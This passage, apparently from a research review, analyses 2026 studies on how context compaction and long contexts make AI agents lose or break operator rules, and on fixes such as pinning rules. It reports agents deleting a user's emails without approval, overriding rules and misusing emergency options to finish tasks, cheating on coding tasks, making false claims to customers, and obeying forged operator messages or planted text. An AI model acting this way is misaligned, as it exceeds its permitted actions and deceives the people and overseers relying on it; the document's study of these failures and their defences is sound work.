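Other methods cut text without rewriting it. A harness can drop the oldest turns, which removes a rule stated at the start once enough text follows it. It can also keep the first and latest turns and cut the middle, which protects an opening instruction but not one that arrives halfway through. Many harnesses also clear old tool results, leaving a note that the tool ran. If the email rule came from a search of the policy store, it becomes an old tool result too, and the harness may clear it along with last week's price lists.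 Hierarchical summarising, by contrast, does rewrite the text. It condenses the history in blocks and then condenses the results, so early text may be rewritten several times.

### The *Governance Decay* experiments

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction changes what an agent does. Each test session opens with a turn that states one rule, followed by a long run of harmless tasks and then a request whose natural completion would break the rule. The request includes all the data the agent needs, and the agent must reply with a single tool call. One of the nine rules, which forbids email to anyone outside the company's domain, is almost the same as the rule in the running example. A program reads the tool call and records a violation if, for example, the recipient's address is outside that domain. Any explanation the model writes doesn't affect the score, and the test harness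 never executes the call.

Chen ran the nine tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 sessions in total. Three of the conditions involved planted content, which can make a rule more likely to be lost. The table gives the violation rates for three of the other four conditions, with each model's rate based on 27 sessions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
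|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was in its context. A single compaction raised the average violation rate to 30%. With no rule at all, the models took the prohibited actions in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid about two-thirds of the rules' effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 took those actions more often after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary presents the pending task as normal business but leaves out the rule against it. This is plausible, but the gap is only six sessions out of 27 for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, and chance could explain both.

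Almost all of the increase in violations came from soft rules. Five of the nine tasks used arbitrary company policies, and compaction raised violations of these by an average of 50 percentage points. The increase was 67 points for a rule to write emails only in English, 62 for the ban on outside email, 43 for both a spending limit and a rule on where to send status reports, and 33 for a rule about which data-centre region to use. The other four tasks used hard norms that models often respect without instructions, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Violations of these rose by only 6 points, because losing a rule changes little when the model would refuse anyway. A system could therefore do well on a safety test made up of obviously harmful requests and still forget most of its operator's own policies.

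### Why the violations happen

Chen checked whether violations resulted from the loss of the rule itself. Three language models judged whether 81 of the compacted contexts still contained the rule, with each case decided by majority vote. None of the 18 sessions in which the rule survived ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the 63 in which it was lost. One judge labelled every rule as missing, so a rule counted as surviving only if the other two both labelled it as present.

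A test on GLM-5.1 separated the effect of deleting a rule from the general effects of a long context. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, and never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The test covered the five soft rules, with 15 sessions for each combination.

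| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM almost never broke the rules in the main experiment, but it broke them in more than half of the sessions when it worked from another model's summary. Its good record came from the summaries it wrote. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen overstates the result in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and the acting model does not. The summary determines whether the acting model can see the rule, and that model's default behaviour affects what it does when the rule is missing. An operator who changes the model that writes the summaries, perhaps to save money, also changes how well the agent keeps its rules.

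Where the rule is placed makes the largest difference. Chen delivered the same soft rules to three models through four channels. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The retrieved version of the company's email rule would usually come from a tool.

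Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Dropping the oldest turns produced violations in 38% of sessions, hierarchical summaries in 36% and ordinary summaries in 26%. Keeping the first turns produced none, as expected, because the test always states the rule in the first turn. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

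Chen then tested the memory components of existing agent frameworks, with 20 sessions for each reported result. DeepSeek's violation rate rose from zero to 65% with a summarising step in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. With the summariser from the related LangMem library, the rate was 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the latest messages removed the rule in every session, and DeepSeek broke it each time. The rate was 35% in OpenAI's agent toolkit, but Chen had supplied the summary, so that result shows only that the toolkit passes on a defective summary. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, so a company that uses it can protect its rules by putting them in those messages. Rules that arrive through memory or conversation can still be lost.

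### How far to trust the figures

*Governance Decay* is a single-author preprint, and its headline rates come from a test that Chen designed to strain the rules. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and defends this as matching advice to developers to compact aggressively. The experiment with different summary lengths suggests that an operator who allows a few hundred words would lose far fewer rules than one who allows fifteen. Each session also ended with a direct request for the forbidden action, so the 30% is the rate at which agents break a rule when asked to after compaction, not the share of all sessions that go wrong.

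No violations occurred in the 189 sessions where the rule was visible, but this result is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 1.6%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − *p*)^189, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%. At that rate, an assistant that received 1,000 forbidden requests a month would comply with about 16. For a single model, with 27 sessions, the same calculation allows a rate of about 10%. Both figures assume independent sessions, but Chen's sessions were repetitions of nine tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

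These problems are too small to explain the difference between 0% and 30%. In a second run, with five of the models and twice as many repetitions, the rise was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

### The inbox case of February 2026

One reported incident closely matches the experiments. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 23 February that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and, in her words, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway and continued while she messaged it to stop, and she ran to the computer to halt it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete her emails, while Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

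Yue's arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. No published log confirms her diagnosis. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she also wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction alone does not explain why the agent ignored her commands to stop, which she had sent only minutes before.

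Wang and colleagues tested the same sequence of events under controlled conditions. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a scripted message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

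The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%). In the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). That is close to Chen's 40%, although the model, task and summary prompt were different. Losing a rule makes a violation much more likely, but in both experiments the agent still behaved acceptably in most cases.

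### How often summaries keep a rule

Estimates of how many rules survive when the context is shortened vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 handwritten instructions into long histories of chat, tool use and web research, and found that an average of 17% survived. The two methods that did not use a generative model to summarise, one of which kept only the last five turns, preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7% and 98%, depending on the material and the summary prompt. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that the users had stated, and 81% of these appeared in the next summary. With a judge from a different model family, the figure was about 75%.

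The settings explain much of the difference. Many of Wang and colleagues' histories were artificial. They built each chat history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, and there is little reason to keep an instruction from the first one in a summary of them all. Most of their summarising models were also small, whereas the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied came from Claude Code, which uses stronger models. But Wang and colleagues also found low survival in more natural material, where no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written into real reports of software problems.

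The 81% average also doesn't show how losses differed between kinds of instruction. In the sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries lost 6% of the requirements describing what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Rules that govern an agent mostly belong to the last two kinds. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition.

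A second experiment by Salle and colleagues used stronger models on long programming tasks. The agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules, which prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and deriving its version from the original. These rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51. This difference between models may explain part of the rise in omissions over time, because Opus compacted least often of the three at the lowest limit and so contributed fewer of the late summaries.

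Agents cheated on these tasks, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started. An agent already copying the original may also have little reason to include the rule against copying in its summary.

Ordinary performance tests would not reveal any of this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changing how often the context was compacted had no measurable effect on task scores. The goal was fixed and the work was saved in files, so the agent could recover most of what it had forgotten by rereading them, but the rules existed only in the context.

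When an agent compacts earlier, more instructions can survive each compaction, but it must compact more often. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of instructions could survive when the history was 10,000 tokens long, far more than at 100,000. In the programming experiments, lowering the limit from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 raised GPT-5.4's average number of compactions from two per run to fifteen. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. In a hypothetical case, a rule with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has a 35% chance of surviving ten.

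### Losses during assembly

A rule can also be lost even when nothing is summarized, because the software that builds each context decides what to include. Santos-Grueiro studied this step using recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, with 1,672 model calls from customer-service tasks in AutoGen and 324 from programming tasks in OpenHands. In the original recordings, ordinary material never took up more than about 11% of the space available to it, so nothing forced the frameworks to cut. Santos-Grueiro therefore artificially increased the pressure on that space and calculated what each framework's context manager would keep. The same rule was either in protected system text or in an early message in the history. The table shows how often it survived.

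| Context manager and position of the rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit, rule in system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit, rule in history | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, first and last messages kept, rule in history | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, oldest messages dropped, rule in system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, oldest messages dropped, rule in history | 100% | 0% | 0% |
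| OpenHands, older messages summarised, rule in history | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Protected text survived at every level of pressure. Rules in the history did badly, although OpenHands kept them until it reached its own limit. In the last row, the rule was weakened, so that a trace remained but no longer forbade everything the original did. Keeping the first and last messages protected far fewer rules here than in Chen's test, because Chen's rule was always in the first turn, and the software can cut a rule that comes early but not first.

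Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that these figures don't show how often deployed agents run out of context space, or how often companies put rules where software can cut them. The OpenHands calls came from only five programming tasks, and the calculation used approximate token counts instead of the providers' own. The calculation also covered only the text that reaches the model, so it could not show whether the model would then misbehave.

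In a separate test of behaviour, five models completed 90 workflow runs without proposing an unsafe action. This is limited reassurance, because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions in every run also contained indirect hints of the policy. In a looser comparison on tasks involving document disclosure, the models took the forbidden action in 4 of 24 runs without the rule and in none of 24 with it. Santos-Grueiro does not treat this comparison as proof that the missing rule caused the violations.

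The difference from Chen's 30% probably comes from the final request. Chen's sessions ended with a request for what the rule forbade, whereas Santos-Grueiro's ended with neutral instructions, such as "resolve the ticket", which the agent could carry out without breaking the rule. A missing rule matters most when an ordinary, helpful response would break it. The running example is such a case, because the employee asks outright for the price list to go to Dana.

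### Putting the rules back

The simplest fix is to put standing rules in the system prompt and use a harness that never compacts it. This works when the operator knows the rules in advance and they fit in the prompt. It does not help with instructions a user gives halfway through a session, or with rules the harness retrieves as they become relevant. A harness that searches the policy store for each request may recover a retrieved rule that compaction removed, but only if the search finds it again.

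Chen proposes pinning for these cases. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot change, and reinserts the exact wording into the context after every compaction. It also checks that the new context still contains the rule. With pinning, violations fell to 0% in all seven models. Pinning the rule for one task added an average of about 47 tokens per compaction, or less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning the whole 40-page policy would add several hundred times as many, so an operator with a long policy has to choose which parts to pin.

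Chen tested whether pinning a rule makes agents so cautious that they refuse legitimate work. Three models received seven permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. They completed 99% of the requests when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was visible in the ordinary history, and refused the rest. The pinned wording may have made it easier to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, though the difference amounts to seven or eight of the 84 sessions in each condition.

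Before a rule can be pinned, somebody or something has to identify it. Chen's method requires a rule that software can quote, which excludes unwritten expectations. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to identify rules automatically. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to the end of every summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the instructions, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. Asking the summariser more firmly to preserve instructions helped much less. On the chat histories, the better of the two models tested with a revised prompt kept 38%.

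The automatic list did worst on instructions that restrict actions, such as the one not to delete emails, and missed about 12% of them. The list is also drawn only from what users write, so it would omit a company policy that the harness had retrieved from a document store. If the harness tracks which passages come from the policy store, it could pin them directly, without using a model to identify them.

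Pinned rules can still be lost when there are too many to fit in the context. Santos-Grueiro built 48 test cases in which space for rules was scarce. When the harness pinned rules without checking whether they fit, it left out some of the applicable rules in 25 cases and called the model anyway. When it first checked whether the complete set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases. Stopping is inconvenient, but the operator learns that something is wrong. Santos-Grueiro also designed a more elaborate system that tracks each rule's origin and scope, but acknowledges that it showed no measured advantage over exact re-insertion with this check.

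O'Neill (2026), in *Grounded Inference*, argues more broadly that engineers should not use the context window for storage, because values and constraints that exist only there can disappear without an error message. A program variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it, but nothing guarantees that text in a prompt will persist. O'Neill offers no measurements. Pinning applies the same principle by keeping the authoritative copy of a rule outside the window.

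Re-inserting rules does not prevent every violation. In Chen's harder tests, surrounding the relevant rule with 15 irrelevant ones caused no violations, but a forged operator message still led the models to break pinned rules in 17% of sessions. When Wang and colleagues restated the user's instruction immediately after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session from that experiment, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. A restated rule may then conflict with a summary that presents the forbidden action as the task.

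## Whether a model follows a rule that is in its context

Models don't always follow a rule that is in their context window. The models that researchers tested in 2026 usually did when the rule was short and came directly from the user. They did much worse when dozens of rules applied at once, or when following a rule in a document would have kept them from finishing a task.

### Influence and enforcement

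A rule in the context influences a model by changing the probabilities of its next words. Suppose the email assistant would send the price list to Dana in half of all cases without the rule and in 0.1% of cases with it. The rule then prevents nearly all the violations, but it is not enforced, because enforcement means that the forbidden action does not happen even when the model proposes it.

*TreeCoder* (2025) applies constraints while a model is writing program code, instead of relying on the prompt alone. Two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, almost never followed basic instructions about the form of their output. When the software blocked explanatory text during generation, they produced usable code in more than 30% and 40% of cases, respectively. Software can recognise an unwanted explanation as it appears, but it cannot determine from the wording of a half-written email whether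 Northfield is an outside company.

Small violation rates add up when an agent acts often. If the assistant breaks the rule in 0.1% of the actions where it applies, and each action is independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 50 emails covered by the rule a day, the assistant would reach 1,000 in 20 working days.

Real actions may not be independent. Suppose the 1,000 actions fall into 20 sessions of 50, and the model either misreads the rule for a whole session or follows it throughout. With the same average rate, the chance of at least one violation is only about 2%, but a bad session contains 50 of them, so the expected number is still one. Risk can also concentrate in one kind of request, which an attacker would look for. One company can then see no violations while another sees them every week.

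A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. A tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Chen's experiments include far fewer trials.

### Attention in a longer context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. An attention head is a small component that gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights, and combines information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. The weight of token *i*, with score *s*_i, is

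*w*_i = e^(*s*_i) / Σ e^(*s*_j)

where the sum covers every token that the head can read. This conversion is the softmax function. The weights always add up to 1, so new text takes some of the weight from the text already there.

Imagine a model with a single head and a rule of 50 tokens, whose scores are 3 higher than those of all the other tokens. Each rule token then has e³, or about 20, times the weight of any other. In a context of *n* tokens, the rule's share of the attention is

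50e³ / (50e³ + *n* − 50)

This is 34% in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 100,000. Researchers call this effect attention dilution.

A model can still follow a rule that gets a small share of its attention. Real models have many heads in many layers, and a single head that locates the rule can pass its content to later layers. Training can also widen the gap between the rule's scores and those of other tokens. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the context length, so in the toy model, raising it from 3 to 6.9 would restore the rule's 34% share at 100,000 tokens. A model that reasons in writing before it acts can also restate the rule shortly before it decides.

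Wu and Gartner cite evidence that attention weights spread more evenly as the context grows, and they infer that every added token weakens the signal from earlier ones. *StateGate* (2026), a method for optimising the prompts of agents that work through long chains of steps, explicitly assumes dilution, meaning that the probability that a model responds to a constraint never rises as the context grows. The toy model shows how this could happen, but measuring how much compliance a given model loses requires experiments.

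In *When the Loop Closes*, Cheng and Song (2026) make the stronger claim that telling a model to ignore part of its context cannot fully remove that text's influence. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so the text always contributes something to the output, and the instruction only adds a competing signal. They conclude that the only reliable way to keep earlier text from affecting the output is to leave it out of the context window.

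Cheng and Song's mathematical premise is correct. It holds even for the exception they allow, where a token's vector is orthogonal to the query, because a score of zero still produces a positive weight. But a positive weight can be negligible. A token whose score is 20 below another's has about two billionths of its weight, which would almost never change the word the model selects. Cheng and Song acknowledge that trained models follow instructions far more reliably than chance, and they claim only that an instruction does not guarantee isolation, which is correct.

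The paper does not measure how often isolation fails. Its evidence comes only from the first author, who built a set of prompts with separate analytical and emotional modes and used it for a few days. When the author asked the model to analyse its own instructions, it listed the structure of the platform operator's system prompt, including 15 top-level sections. A company that doesn't want its assistant to reveal a discount to customers is therefore safer keeping the discount out of the context than adding a rule against mentioning it.

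### The effect of length

An early study, *Lost in the Middle* (2024), found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input. It predates all the models in use today. Chroma, which makes a database for embedding search, tested 18 newer models (including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) in *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks.

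Obeying a rule throughout a long conversation is a different task from finding a fact in a long text. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several experiments that come closer to testing whether models obey rules in this way. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test, models had to spend 50 turns following constraints taken from real conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several. Another language model judged the answers, so these figures depend partly on how accurately it judged.

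A long context can also disrupt the refusals that models learn in training. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the original. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

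Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test, but it did not become more dangerous, because it also lost the ability to do the tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but this may also have been confusion, since its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task description instead of after it, which suggests that the distance between an instruction and the point where the model acts on it matters. However, the experiment tested general safety training, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models follow an operator's own rules.

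### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Rules that govern agents are mostly prohibitions, and some evidence suggests that prohibitions weaken faster than instructions to do something. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model worked through a simulated software fault. At the second turn it read a file of eight formatting rules, of which three required something and five prohibited something. Between turns 5 and 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

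Gamage recorded compliance with each rule separately for four of the models. The table gives the results for three of them. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed every rule at both depths shown in the table. Each figure comes from 30 trials with no extra material in the context.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 → 25 | Nemotron 120B, turn 5 → 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
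| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| Never the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

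The paper's headline result, that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% to 33% by turn 16, describes one rule in one model. Most of the decline concerns the rule against bullet points, though Mistral also had trouble with the rule against code blocks. Compliance with the other prohibitions remained high, and Qwen often broke the positive instruction about the audit tag. Gamage describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but the models read them from a file during the conversation, so the results may be more relevant to retrieved rules than to rules in the system prompt.

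Dilution is only one possible explanation. Bullet points are common in long technical reports, so the rule against them opposed a strong habit. Each earlier "STATUS:" in the conversation also gave the model an example to copy, but avoiding a bullet point left no example. Any bullet point the model did use would have been an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of such examples from dilution.

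In other tests, models were not generally worse at following prohibitions than other rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a ban on commas every time and avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time. It included required keywords 98% of the time, but met an exact character count only 62% of the time. Whether a rule required counting made more difference than whether it was a prohibition. Kutomanov's review also describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing a second, harder task. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly fell for prohibitions.

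A model is probably most likely to break a prohibition that forbids what it would otherwise do, as the email rule does. Gamage tested only formatting rules, and notes that rules about disclosing data may weaken at a different rate.

### Many rules at once

If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently, it will follow all ten in about 60% of its answers. With 80 rules, it will follow all of them in less than 2% of its answers, or in 45% if it follows each rule 99% of the time. *StateGate* derives the same exponential decline from its assumptions.

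Experimental results are consistent with the direction of this calculation. In a study that Kutomanov reviews, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one. In an earlier test, IFScale, 20 models had to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. The best model included 68% of them. When the number of words was high, most errors were omissions, which is further evidence against treating positive instructions as safe.

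Kutomanov's own experiment was designed to measure how many rules a model can follow, without the complications of ordinary language. Each rule was an instruction to GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so every replacement was either right or wrong. Across 2,958 requests, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. This fell to 18 or 19 rules when the text had the highest density of words to replace. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the method is more valuable than the number.

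Some ways of checking compliance can miss many failures. Kutomanov reports that in the multiple-instruction study that tested GPT-4o, a judge model passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%. An operator who relies on one model to check another could therefore greatly overestimate compliance.

Every rule in these tests applied to every answer, while most clauses in a company policy have nothing to do with a given email. That difference may be why irrelevant rules did no harm in Chen's test. Real instructions for agents are still hard to follow because they mix formats, conditions and descriptions of tools. In AgentIF, a 2025 test built from actual agent prompts, the best models satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases.

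### When the rule blocks the task

An agent that has read and understood a rule may still break it to finish its work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a case in which a user told a coding agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed core configuration files, and the system then failed to start.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict in 97 office scenarios. The agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, and the right response was to do what it could and report back. For example, a payment might need two signatures when the payment tool showed only one. Each scenario had one version in which the user stated the rule and another in which the agent found it in an internal document. The study also compared ordinary runs with runs that pushed the agent to finish, through instructions such as "don't stop until it's fully done"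 and automatic messages whenever it stopped early.

Across 12 models whose weights anyone can download, the average violation rates were:

| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No push to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Push to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

These averages combine two very different groups of models. Without the push, six models violated the document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With the push, GLM 5.3 violated them in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

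The agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it. With the push, the rule had already appeared in a tool result in 98.3% of the violations of document rules. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The sample covered only cases where the model broke the rule with the push and followed it without, so it may not represent the other violations. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. Many used an emergency option meant for other circumstances. One agent noted that such an option was for re-sending payments a bank had returned, then used it to release a payment that lacked a signature.

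Dilution in a very long context doesn't seem to explain these results. The median run without the push used about 255,000 input tokens over 18 model calls, which suggests around 14,000 tokens per call. With the push, it was about 23,000 tokens per call.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules in the user's instruction than to rules they find in their working environment. This is a likely reason for the gap, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the instruction that stated the rule also identified the items it covered. An agent that found the rule in a document had to work out which items it covered by combining the document with what the tools showed. A company whose assistant retrieves the email rule from a policy store would face both difficulties.

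Formatting tests predict this kind of failure poorly. Gemma 4 31B was nearly perfect in Gamage's experiment, but here, with no pressure to finish, it broke 66% of the rules given in documents. It broke 1.5% of the same rules when the user stated them.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found a similar gap between knowledge and action for more general dangers. Agents recognised more than 98% of risks when the researchers described them in the abstract, and between 60.3% and 88.4% when the risk appeared in a concrete sequence of actions. When the agents carried out the tasks themselves, they acted safely in 4.8% to 25.6% of cases. A compliance officer who asks an assistant to explain the email policy therefore learns little about whether the assistant will follow it.

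### Models of late 2026

The office scenarios included no proprietary flagship models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model attempted each of 41 office tasks three times, in simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The rate for each of the four best models was between 22% and 24%.

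In a minority of these violations, 13 runs by five models, the model acted against a policy it had read. In almost all of those runs, the model tried to delete records that the company had to keep, in a task where a simulated senior employee pressed for the deletion. The 19 models ran that task 57 times in total, and close to a fifth of those runs failed in this way. Among the other violations, the largest group was false claims, such as telling a customer that a record was up to date when the system had refused the change. The next largest came from planted text.

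The count of 13 probably understates the number of broken rules. Another 249 runs sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, and the instructions for some tasks had stated which data was confidential. But in two tasks, the operator's instructions told the agent to mislead a customer, for example by saying that a refund request was under review when nobody had submitted it. Sadon and colleagues counted obeying those instructions as a violation. Their overall rate measures good conduct in an office, which includes more than following the operator's rules.

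A model may also have a low violation rate because it completes few tasks. Amazon's Nova Pro, one of the four best models, did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 88 of 123. Violation rates also varied by subject. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 33 runs involving patient records, refunds and orders, but had violations in 12 of 36 runs involving confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 12 violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders and 3 in 36 on confidential fields and planted documents.

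Some older weaknesses have shrunk in particular models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini broke at least one of Gamage's formatting rules in nearly every trial at turn 5, whereas Gemma 4 31B almost never did, even at turn 25. The best models in Lee and colleagues' scenarios usually stopped when a rule blocked the task. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Sonnet 5 broke rules in more than half of its runs in the October test and ranked below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, released in August 2026, was among the six worst models in the office scenarios.

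### Sensitivity to wording

A model can respond differently to two phrasings of the same rule. According to Kutomanov's review, Dong and colleagues gave models several versions of each task, with the wording rearranged or a distracting detail added. A model received credit for a task only if it succeeded on every version. Scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 61.8% for others.

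Part of that drop would occur even if wording had no effect. A model that succeeds on any one version 90% of the time will succeed on all three only 73% of the time if the results are independent, a relative drop of 19%. GPT-5's result could therefore be mostly ordinary inconsistency, but chance would not easily explain a drop of more than 60% in a competent model.

No single layout for rules works best for every model either. Eliav tried different formats and placed the rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. Placement mattered about as much as format, but a layout that made one model follow the rules better could make another follow them worse. An operator who changes models would have to test the rules again.

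The wording of a task can make a model less likely to follow a rule, even when the rule stays the same. *Unfinished-Bench* reports 439 pairs of runs, identical except for the push to finish, in which the agent broke the rule only when pushed. In half of these pairs, it broke the rule before any automatic message arrived, when the only push came from the opening instructions to complete the work. Many operators include similar instructions to stop agents from giving up too early.

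### What improves compliance

Repeating the rules near the end of the context has produced some of the largest gains in compliance. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow up to six formatting requirements that accumulated over 20 turns. Restating them all at the end of the input raised the share of requirements met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. In Mittal's experiment, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

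If compliance declines steadily, it matters when a rule is repeated. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. But these intervals are based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below 50%, which is far too late for a rule about confidential files. Repetition also helps less when the rule is already prominent in the context and the model breaks it to complete the task. Repeating the rule did not stop every deletion in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, and many of Lee and colleagues' agents wrote the rule down themselves shortly before breaking it.

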